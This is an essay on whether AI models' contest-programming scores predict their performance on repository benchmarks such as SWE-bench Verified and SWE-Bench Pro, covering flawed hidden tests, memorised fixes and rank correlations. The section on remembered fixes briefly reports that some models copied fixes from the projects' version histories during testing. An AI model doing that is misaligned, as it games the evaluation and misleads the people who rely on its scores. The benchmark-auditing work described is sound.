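Suppose a contest problem gives a shop's profit or loss on each of up to 200,000 days, and a contestant's program must count the periods of consecutive days that add up to exactly zero. The problem statement specifies the range of the numbers, the input and output formats, and the time and memory limits. Typical limits are one or two seconds and 256 MB, according to *A-ProS* (2026), a paper on AI systems that solve contest problems.

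There are about 20 billion periods, so adding up each one would take too long. A contestant can keep a running total instead. Let *P*ⱼ be the total profit of the first *j* days, with *P*₀ = 0. The profits for days *i* + 1 to *j* add up to *P*ⱼ − *P*ᵢ, which is zero exactly when the two totals are equal, so the problem is to count pairs of equal running totals. If the daily profits are 2, −1, −1, 3 and −3, the running totals are 0, 2, 1, 0, 3 and 0. Zero appears three times, which gives three pairs, one for each period (days 1 to 3, days 4 to 5 and days 1 to 5). A program that stores a count of each total needs only one pass through the list.

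If the shop broke even every day, the answer would be about 20 billion, but a standard 32-bit integer can't hold a number above about 2.1 billion. A program that stores the answer in one would work on small examples but fail a hidden test. The correct program is perhaps fifteen lines long, and nobody has to read it after the contest. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) notes that contestants often rely on personal templates and macros. Colleagues on a shared project would probably find these annoying.

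### A repository task: a method that Django overwrites

Django is a Python framework for building websites. If a shop stores a shirt's size as "S" with the label "Small", Django creates a method, `get_size_display`, that returns the label. A user reported that when programmers wrote their own version of such a method, Django overwrote it.

The report described the symptom but not the cause. An engineer might first reproduce the problem by writing a small class whose own `get_size_display` method returns "Small (runs large)" and checking that Django still displays "Small". Then she has to find the responsible code. Searching for the method's name would miss it, because Django builds the name from a pattern while the program runs.

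*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how an AI agent fixed this bug. The agent searched the part of Django that handles database models for names beginning with `get_` and ending with `_display`, which led it to two files. One installed the automatic method without checking whether the class already had its own. The agent added the check after 37 actions in total.

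Even a one-line check can break something. Suppose a class for children's shirts inherits from the general shirt class but has its own labels. If the check also counts inherited methods, Django will find the method it made for the general class, skip making a new one, and leave the children's shirts with the wrong labels. The engineer has to think about code that isn't in the report, follow Django's conventions, and run its existing tests.

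| Skill | Break-even program | Django fix |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the user wants | Not needed | Needed |
| Reproducing someone else's bug | Not needed | Needed |
| Searching unfamiliar code | Not needed | Most of the work |
| Finding a faster method | Main difficulty | Not needed |
| Estimating time and memory | Needed | Rarely matters |
| Writing correct code | Needed | Needed |
| Anticipating unusual cases | Needed (huge answers) | Needed (inherited methods) |
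| Following a project's conventions | Not needed | Needed |
| Preserving existing behaviour | Not needed | Needed |
| Working against the clock | Needed | Sometimes useful |

*Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026) divides contest skill into two layers. The first is solving problems and writing working programs. The second is doing so quickly while choosing among problems and managing penalties. The first layer overlaps more with an engineer's job.

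People disagree about how much this overlap matters. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) calls contest programming "the opposite of real engineering" and recommends reducing it to under 5% of the code that developers use to train models. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) argues that the ICPC format suits engineering well because it rewards teams only for delivering correct, efficient programs under constraints. "Opposite" is too strong, since the contestant who overlooks the 20 billion case would make the same mistake in the shop's accounts. But ICPC applies its strict standard only to new programs that nobody uses yet, while the Django engineer can write a correct line and still break other people's websites.

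### How SWE-bench makes tasks from GitHub issues

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from real fixes like this one. GitHub users report bugs and request features in "issues". Programmers propose changes in "pull requests", which a project's maintainers can accept, or "merge". Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

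For each task, the model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Its changes must pass two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the changes resolve the issue. For example, a user of the algebra library SymPy reported that the function `kernS` crashed on (2*x*)/(*x* − 1), and the test checks that the function now returns that expression. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, so they catch changes that break existing behaviour. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

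The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, not counting tests. The programmers' own fixes changed an average of 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model in the original study, solved 1.96% of the tasks when it was given files found by keyword search. It solved 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the real fix had changed, and 5.9% when they showed it mainly the lines near the fix. Finding the code was therefore an obstacle, but Claude 2 still failed about 94% of the tasks when the researchers had found the code for it.

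### Why OpenAI filtered the tasks

Some of the original tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers eventually decided to phase out the setting and warn anyone who used it. To pass the hidden test, a model had to produce their warning word for word, but it couldn't see the discussion in which they had chosen the wording.

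OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks for problems like this. Three people reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI excluded 68.3% and chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

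GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench, partly because Verified has a higher share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks that the developers judged equally difficult, so the original benchmark probably understated what models could do.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, reports the following estimates of how long each remaining fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase.

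| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Three tasks | Not given |

The time estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four issues from the shortest category, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The engineers may not have known the codebases, which would explain some of the extra time. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are new features and 4% reorganise existing code. Nearly half come from Django, and five projects supply more than 80%.

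Brand and Denain think a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium issues in Python projects without help. But engineers also have to handle vague complaints, and the filtering kept issues with clear descriptions and unambiguous solutions, so the sample of engineering work is biased, as Brand and Denain point out.

### How repository benchmarks come to resemble contests

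Filtering out unclear issues made the benchmark fairer, but also more like a contest. Every task comes from a merged fix and has a fixed set of hidden tests, so it is known to be solvable. The scikit-learn maintainers might have replied that the setting was working as intended and closed the issue without changing any code. That can be the right response in real work, but not in a SWE-bench task, which always requires a code change.

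*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor from the company Scale AI, has longer tasks and even more detailed instructions. It excludes very small changes, and the remaining fixes average 107 lines across four files. It also adds a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests will call. One task is to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, use Google Books when its other sources lack information about a book. The requirements give the new function's name, the file it belongs in, the information it must collect, and what it should do if Google finds several matches. An engineer would normally have to decide most of this herself or ask someone.

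When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions if they differ from the original. Some of the drop may also be because the requirements contained part of what an engineer would normally have to work out. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to read the failed solutions and count how many a maintainer would have accepted.

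### Where the tests were wrong

A contest's hidden tests check only a program's output, so contestants can organise and name their code however they like. Repository tests often call particular functions inside the code. If the original programmer added a function during the fix, the tests may call it by a name that isn't in the issue.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A solution that draws the diagrams correctly but gives that function another name fails before the tests start. Another task, from SymPy, describes one missing solution to an equation, but its tests also cover two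 other issues that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required unstated details of the code, as in the Pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for unstated functions, as in the SymPy task. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

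The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model found them hard. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't check. The year before, Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of only 5–10%, partly by inspecting 40 tasks that none of five leading systems solved. If the 82 tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so Verified had little room left to measure improvement. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

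OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a check of 100 random Pro tasks. In one task, users must be able to register for a forum without an email address, but the tests always supply one. In another, the tests check whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and the expected answer is "false", so a correct program fails. Claude did much of the checking, so the post's overall counts need confirmation, but readers can verify these two examples themselves.

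OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) broken, while five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict and others too lenient, and some instructions left out requirements or were misleading. OpenAI notes that programmers write a pull request's tests to check that particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do.

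Models' best score on Pro had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of broken tasks, and 482 by the higher count. The best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps 105 or more. Lenient tests were the main flaw in only about 30 tasks according to the first review and 69 according to the engineers, which is probably too few to explain all these passes. In the other cases, the model may have guessed the unstated details from the project's conventions, or remembered them.

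### Remembered fixes

A model can reproduce a fix from its training data, which includes public code and therefore the repaired versions of these projects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't clearly specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

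OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for one Django bug, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. OpenAI picked these examples because they were striking, so they show that memorisation happens, but not how often. Chen and colleagues tried to measure how often by giving models parts of each issue but no access to the code. For every model they tested, human judges found signs of specific memories in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled details of the fix or its tests.

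A model that remembers a fix might have solved the task without it. To estimate how much memory helps, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removes tasks whose fixes models had probably seen. It counts a fix as seen if the model appears to have trained on the project and the repaired code was still there at the end of the model's training period. The leading system's score fell from 394 out of 500 (78.8%) to 130 out of 174 (74.7%). Among the top ten systems, scores fell by 5–12% of their original value overall, and by at least 20% on tasks estimated to take one to four hours, though only 21 to 25 of those longer tasks remained per system. The drops may also partly reflect harder problems, because the remaining fixes are mostly ones that programmers later removed or rewrote.

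Chen and colleagues avoided that weakness by keeping the same tasks and disguising the code. They replaced names consistently throughout each project, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and rearranged and reworded some of the code without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The agent that had fixed the Django display method in 37 actions needed 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised code.

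New names could also make the code harder to understand for someone who had never seen it. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This supports the memorisation explanation, but the test was small. On Verified, the model had solved about a quarter fewer issues when they were disguised. The same drop on the newer issues would have been only four or five issues, a difference that could easily be missed by chance.

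A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories. Epoch AI deletes the later history from its copies of the SWE-Bench Verified projects to prevent this.

### What a gap between the two scores could mean

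The gap between a model's scores on contest problems and on a repository benchmark may not show how much worse it is at engineering, because some repository tasks may be flawed and the model may have memorized the fixes for others. Suppose it solves 90% of the contest problems and 63% of the repository tasks, a gap of 27 points. If 16 of every 100 repository tasks are impossible to pass fairly, the model solved 63 of the 84 sound tasks, or 75%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. If it had also memorized the fixes for half of those 84 tasks, it solved only 21 of the other 42, or 50%, and the gap grows to 40 points.

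The choice of harness also adds uncertainty to the scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a basic command-line harness and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding agent, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Even if we could correct for all of this perfectly, contest and repository scores wouldn't be on a common scale, because contest organisers could lower the 90% contest score to 40% by choosing harder problems.

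Like FrontierMath's faulty problems, tests that reject correct solutions probably distort models' scores more than their ranking. Memorisation can distort the ranking too, because models differ in what they have seen, and this would make any correlation between contest and repository scores less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that when likely memorised tasks were removed from Verified, the scores of higher-scoring models generally fell less, which suggests that better memory was not the main reason for their higher scores.

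Outsiders can't easily correct the scores because OpenAI published the results of both audits but not its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He wants every leaderboard to include a record of such checks and a second score on its cleaner tasks. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks for testing models, which would make repository benchmarks even more like contests. *SWE Atlas* (2026), by contrast, leaves its instructions deliberately incomplete and grades the work against a list of criteria.

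## Do models that score higher on contest coding also score higher on repository tasks?

Testing whether models rank in the same order on contests and repository tasks requires both scores for many models. The scores should preferably come from one evaluator, because developers who report their own results often choose different harnesses.

### Six models by hand

Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, has run both kinds of test. Its *IOI* leaderboard, updated in October 2026, covers 44 models on the 18 problems from the informatics olympiads of 2024 to 2026. Each model works inside a coding agent, gets only the information a contestant would get, and receives no feedback from the official tests before it stops. Vals AI also tested many of these models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the same minimal harness for each, with only a command line.

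The table shows the model with the highest IOI score from each of six developers, counting only models with both scores. For each model, *d* is the difference between its places in the two rankings.

| Model | IOI | Place | SWE-bench Verified | Place | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.2% | 1 | 96.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 84.3% | 2 | 97.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 68.9% | 3 | 85.6% | 5 | 4 |
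| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 68.4% | 4 | 95.4% | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 67.8% | 5 | 80.8% | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 47.6% | 6 | 95.6% | 3 | 9 |

The six models' ranks on the olympiad problems and on code repair have a Spearman correlation of 0.54. The squared rank differences add up to 16, so the formula 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) gives 1 − 96/210. Most of the disagreement comes from Grok 4.6, which ranks last on the olympiad problems and third on code repair.

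A coefficient of 0.54 from six models is very weak evidence that the two tests are related. If they were unrelated, all 720 ways of ordering the six models on the second test would be equally likely, and about 30% of them would give a coefficient at least this far from zero. With five models there are only 120 orders, and only perfect agreement or perfect reversal reaches the usual 5% significance level. Those two orders have a combined probability of 2/120, or 1.7%. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.9, and the probability of a result at least that extreme in either direction is 10/120, or 8.3%.

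The choice of models also strongly affects the coefficient. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.6% on the IOI problems and 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with it in the table lowers the coefficient from 0.54 to 0.20.

### All 22 models with both scores

Using all 22 models that appear on both leaderboards avoids having to choose among them, and gives a correlation coefficient of 0.43 between IOI and SWE-bench scores. In 151 of the 231 possible pairs (65%), the model with the higher IOI score also had the higher SWE-bench score, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

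This result is barely significant at the 5% level, and the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Even that range is probably too narrow, because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other and so aren't independent observations. For example, three of Google's four Gemini models rank nine or ten places lower on SWE-bench than on the IOI, and excluding all four raises the correlation among the remaining 18 models to 0.58.

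The correlation may be lower partly because the comparison omits the strongest contest models. Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new releases because scores had become too high, so GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which solved all 18 IOI problems, have no repository score on this list. Correlations are usually weaker when one end of the range is missing. Selecting for overall ability can weaken them further, as it did among the programmers a company had hired.

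SWE-bench Verified also has flawed tasks, about 82 of its 500 according to OpenAI's audit. If passing those tasks requires inside knowledge, the highest fair score is roughly 84%, and 14 of the 22 models scored above that. Claude Opus 5 passed 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Small differences near the top of the list could therefore reflect how much each model memorized.

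The crowding near the top doesn't seem to explain the modest correlation, though. On the 42 tasks that would take an experienced engineer one to four hours, the 22 models' scores still range from 43% to 100%. The rank correlation between their scores on those tasks and their IOI scores is 0.38, slightly lower than for the whole benchmark.

Contest scores are even less useful for estimating a model's actual score on repository tasks. All 22 models scored higher on SWE-bench than on the IOI, by 5 to 73 percentage points. Inkling Small scored 9.3% on the olympiad problems and 82.2% on the repository tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored six times as high on the olympiad problems but slightly lower, 80.0%, on the repository tasks.

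Fixing GitHub issues is only a proxy for usefulness. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found that access to models with higher repository scores did not significantly increase the share of developers' changes that projects merged.

### A contest test that has stopped working

Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* is a source of contest scores besides the IOI. It reports results on more than 1,000 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder and LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. It includes 20 of the 22 models, and the correlation between their LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified scores is −0.08.

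That number alone doesn't show that contest skill is unrelated to repository work, because LiveCodeBench scores correlate hardly any better with scores on the IOI, the other contest test. The coefficient between the two contest tests is 0.13 for these 20 models, compared with 0.42 between the IOI and SWE-bench. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first of the 20 on the IOI and seventeenth on LiveCodeBench.

Saturation is the most likely reason. All 20 models scored between 80.5% and 89.5% on LiveCodeBench, and Vals AI has retired it for the same reason it retired SWE-bench Verified. When scores are this close, an unlucky run or a few memorized solutions can move a model several places in the ranking. The problems also date from 2023 to 2025, so all of these models could have trained on published solutions. The IOI set is at least partly protected, since the 2026 problems came out after many of the models had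 finished training. Average scores on it fell from 61% on the 2024 problems to 53% on the 2026 ones. Models may have seen some of the older problems in training, or the 2026 contest may just have been harder.

Contest tests also differ greatly in difficulty. In September 2025, Vals AI (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex ranked second on LiveCodeBench and first on SWE-bench, but scored only 9.8% on the IOI. Whether contest ability appeared to go with repository ability therefore depended on which contest test was used.

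It's easy to get the opposite result out of LiveCodeBench by choosing models from different periods.

| Model | Released | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | March 2025 | 35.1% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 83.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 89.0% | 97.0% |

The five models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1. By the calculation above, that is significant even with only five models. However, the models were also released in that order. Newer models did better on both tests, which would be true even if the two skills were unrelated and developers had improved both.

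### Correlations and the calendar

The same problem affects the most widely cited figures. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in its public collection, calculating a Spearman coefficient for each pair that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. It then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (One sentence of the write-up gives the last two figures the wrong way round, but the summary says that agreement is higher within categories.)

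A test's subject seems to matter less than one would expect, since 0.68 is nearly as high as 0.79. A contest test and a repository test would both count as "coding", so these medians don't show how well those two kinds of test agree. But both medians are well above the 0.43 from the Vals AI scores, and Epoch AI's own warnings help explain why.

The data are sparse because evaluators don't run every model on every benchmark. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. Evaluators also choose which models to test, so the shared models may not be typical.

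The second concerns release dates. Newer models are usually trained with more computing power and score higher on almost everything. METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. Another benchmark in the collection, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so there is much more room for its ranking to differ from another test's. A high correlation between two tests may therefore reflect the span of release dates rather than anything the tests have in common.

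*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes a similar point about treating models like people who sit an intelligence test. Developers design each new model to improve on the last, often with particular benchmarks in mind, so models are not independent of one another in the way that people more or less are.

Statisticians can remove the effect of a third variable with a partial correlation. Let *a* be the correlation between contest and repository scores, and let *b* and *c* be the correlations of those two scores with release date. Put all three variables on a scale with standard deviation 1. The date then predicts *b* times itself of the contest score and *c* times itself of the repository score. Subtracting those predictions leaves two remainders, which have variances 1 − *b*² and 1 − *c*² and a covariance of *a* − *bc*. The correlation between the remainders is

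(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

Suppose that the two scores correlate at 0.80, and that each correlates at 0.85 with release date. These numbers are invented, but not unusual for models released over several years. Controlling for release date reduces the correlation between the scores to (0.80 − 0.7225)/(1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28, which is weak. The contest score then accounts for only about 8% of the variation in repository scores that release date doesn't explain.

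The partial correlation depends heavily on the two benchmarks' correlations with date. If those were 0.80 instead of 0.85, it would be 0.44, and if they were 0.90, it would be −0.05. Correlations with date are usually estimated from a few dozen models, so a single published correlation between two benchmarks is only weak evidence of how scores are related among models of the same age.

Holding the date fixed can also remove too much. If newer models are better at both contests and repository tasks because they reason better in general, the formula removes that real shared ability along with everything else that changed over time. The raw correlation is more useful for predicting whether a much better contest score next year will come with better repository work. A company choosing between models on sale today needs the correlation among models of roughly the same date. The 22 models that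 Vals AI tested all came out in 2026, so 0.43 is much closer to the second kind of figure.

### One dimension of ability

Dozens of benchmarks make hundreds of pairs to compare, so researchers look for a simpler description. One is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, after noticing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

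Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a dimension. It takes a weighted sum of each model's test scores, choosing the weights so that the sum captures as much of the variation among models as possible. This sum is the first component, and each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains. If *k* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance.

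A large share can be weak evidence of a common ability. With only two tests, the formula gives a share of (1 + *r*)/2, which is half even when the tests are unrelated. The 22 models' ranks on the IOI and SWE-bench have a correlation of 0.43, which gives a share of about 71%, yet the contest scores put a third of the pairs of models in the wrong order for SWE-bench.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes models with at least eight scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of the school mathematics contest, had a weight of 0.28. Aider Polyglot, which Epoch AI describes elsewhere as testing self-contained problems rather than work in large repositories, had 0.29. SWE-bench Verified, which tests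 repository tasks, had 0.23. So models that were strong overall tended to do well on both short contest-like problems and repository tasks.

Epoch AI's analysis correlates each test with a general component and doesn't directly compare contests with repository work. Two tests that each correlate at 0.7 with that component could correlate with each other at anything from −0.02 to 1. The method may also overstate the agreement somewhat. Many models were missing scores, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which tends to make the data look more orderly than they are.

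The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as doing office tasks or operating a computer, and negative weights to two tests of visual understanding and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

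The second component contrasts agentic work with advanced mathematics and vision, rather than engineering with contests. Neither SWE-bench Verified nor the mock AIME was among the tests with the largest weights on it, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

Factor analyses from 2026 add little about how contest coding relates to repository tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 21% of the models had a score on SWE-bench Verified, so his main analyses used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, as their only test of coding.

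Krakauer also found signs that the general factor was weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. But the later group had only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm the change.

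The number of factors also seems to depend on which models and tests are analysed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. One found three factors (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning) in the scores of 29 models. The other found a factor that contributed to every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. According to Krakauer, the second study was by Ilić and Gignac, who had scores for 591 models and preferred to call the factor "achievement" rather than intelligence.

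Even everyday coding may not be one skill. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages on several kinds of code completion. The rank correlations between categories ranged from 0.16 to 0.74, with the lowest between using programming interfaces correctly and understanding what a piece of code is for. With only nine models, each counted once per language, the individual correlations are uncertain. Still, if scores on two kinds of ordinary coding can correlate that weakly, a coefficient of 0.43 between olympiad problems and GitHub issues is not especially low.

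### What developers chose to improve

The Claude pattern has continued in newer models. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Its *Domain-specific ECI* uses the same scale but counts only the benchmarks in one field, so a model's software score can be compared with its general score. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that most generations of Claude had scored higher on software engineering, and lower on mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

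When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and had shifted its focus towards real-world tasks. Few developers have said so openly that they gave contests a lower priority.

The model's mathematics scores fit the statement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which was released two months earlier, have the same general index of 141. But on the mock AIME, a contest-style test, Epoch AI lists Claude at 58% and o1 at 73%, a large difference for two models with the same index.

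The evidence on contest programming is less clear. On Vals AI's LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking scored 60.4%, ten points above o1 but ten points below DeepSeek R1, a January 2025 model with a slightly lower general index. If Anthropic neglected programming contests, its model still beat one of its two obvious rivals at them. Anthropic said only that it had optimized "somewhat less" for competition problems, and nobody outside the company knows how much less, so we can't treat the comparison as a controlled experiment.

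Google's recent models, by contrast, seem stronger on contests than on repository tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash did well on LiveCodeBench and respectably on the IOI, but came near the bottom of the 22 models on SWE-bench Verified. What Google trained them on could explain this. The bare command-line harness could also suit them badly, since Vals AI's scores measure how well a model works with the tools it was given.

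### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities at once.

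Contest and repository scores can easily be highly correlated even if practising contest problems adds nothing to repository skill. Suppose each score is the sum of two effects, one from how much a developer spends on its model overall and one from how much it emphasises that particular skill. If, to use invented numbers, the spending effect has a standard deviation of 10 points and the emphasis effects vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 each, the two scores correlate at 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.80.

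In the history of AI, skill at one task has sometimes carried over to others and sometimes not. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was far better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text, and they also beat specialised systems at translation, summarising and many other tasks that nobody had trained them for separately.

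The Claude component is some evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to the fact that developers spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries. They would need these environments less if general training were enough. This is also inconclusive, because practice in one industry might improve a model's work in others.

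Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that they can't have trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world a model would have had no reason to develop the ability, so its general score would predict little. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what was in the training data and so can't tell what is unusual. People also pay more attention to tests that leading models fail, so the published ones may give too pessimistic a picture.

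Haznitrama and colleagues have tried something close to this with three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player has to find a token hidden under one of several boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Scores on the three tests correlated positively with standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts, but the tests also measured abilities that the benchmarks missed. When the boxes appeared only as images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 on the easy version, and its scores varied widely between identical runs. Human players averaged 0.96 without even seeing a record of their earlier moves. Only ten models took the tests. Descriptions of all three tests are also common in the psychological literature, so this isn't quite the test on unfamiliar material that Epoch AI had in mind.

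The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to train a model on either contest or repository coding and measure its performance on the other. Correlations across finished models can't separate them, however many models are included. These correlations also depend on what developers choose to fund. If the link is contingent on those choices, a developer that stopped working on contests could release a model that is excellent at software engineering but scores poorly on contests. If several developers did so, the correlation of 0.43 could disappear within a generation of models.

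## How do contest-strong models do on work closer to an engineer's job?

Even SWE-bench tasks resemble contest problems, with a written request, a lone solver and hidden tests. In 2026, several groups built benchmarks that drop one or more of these features. GPT-6 Astra, which solved all 18 of Vals AI's olympiad problems, has been run on many of these benchmarks. It fully solved 15 of 17 tasks on one and 8 of 101 on another.

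### Copying a program without a specification

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could write a new program that behaves the same way as an existing one. The agents could run the existing program and read its user documentation, but they could not read its source code and got no problem statement. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video, and the median one has 8,635 lines of code.

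Suppose the program is a calculator, and its documentation says only that it divides numbers. The agent has to run it to learn whether it shows 1/3 as 0.33 or 0.333, and what happens when someone divides by zero. It can find every answer this way, but only if it thinks to check. Yang and colleagues compare running the program to a developer asking a product manager what the software should do.

To grade the copies, the researchers had another agent try many inputs on the original program and record the results. For the median program, a copy had to match 770 of these results. Because the tests check only behaviour, a correct copy can't fail because of a function's name, as a correct solution could in some SWE-bench tasks. The researchers also checked that no test used a command missing from the documentation.

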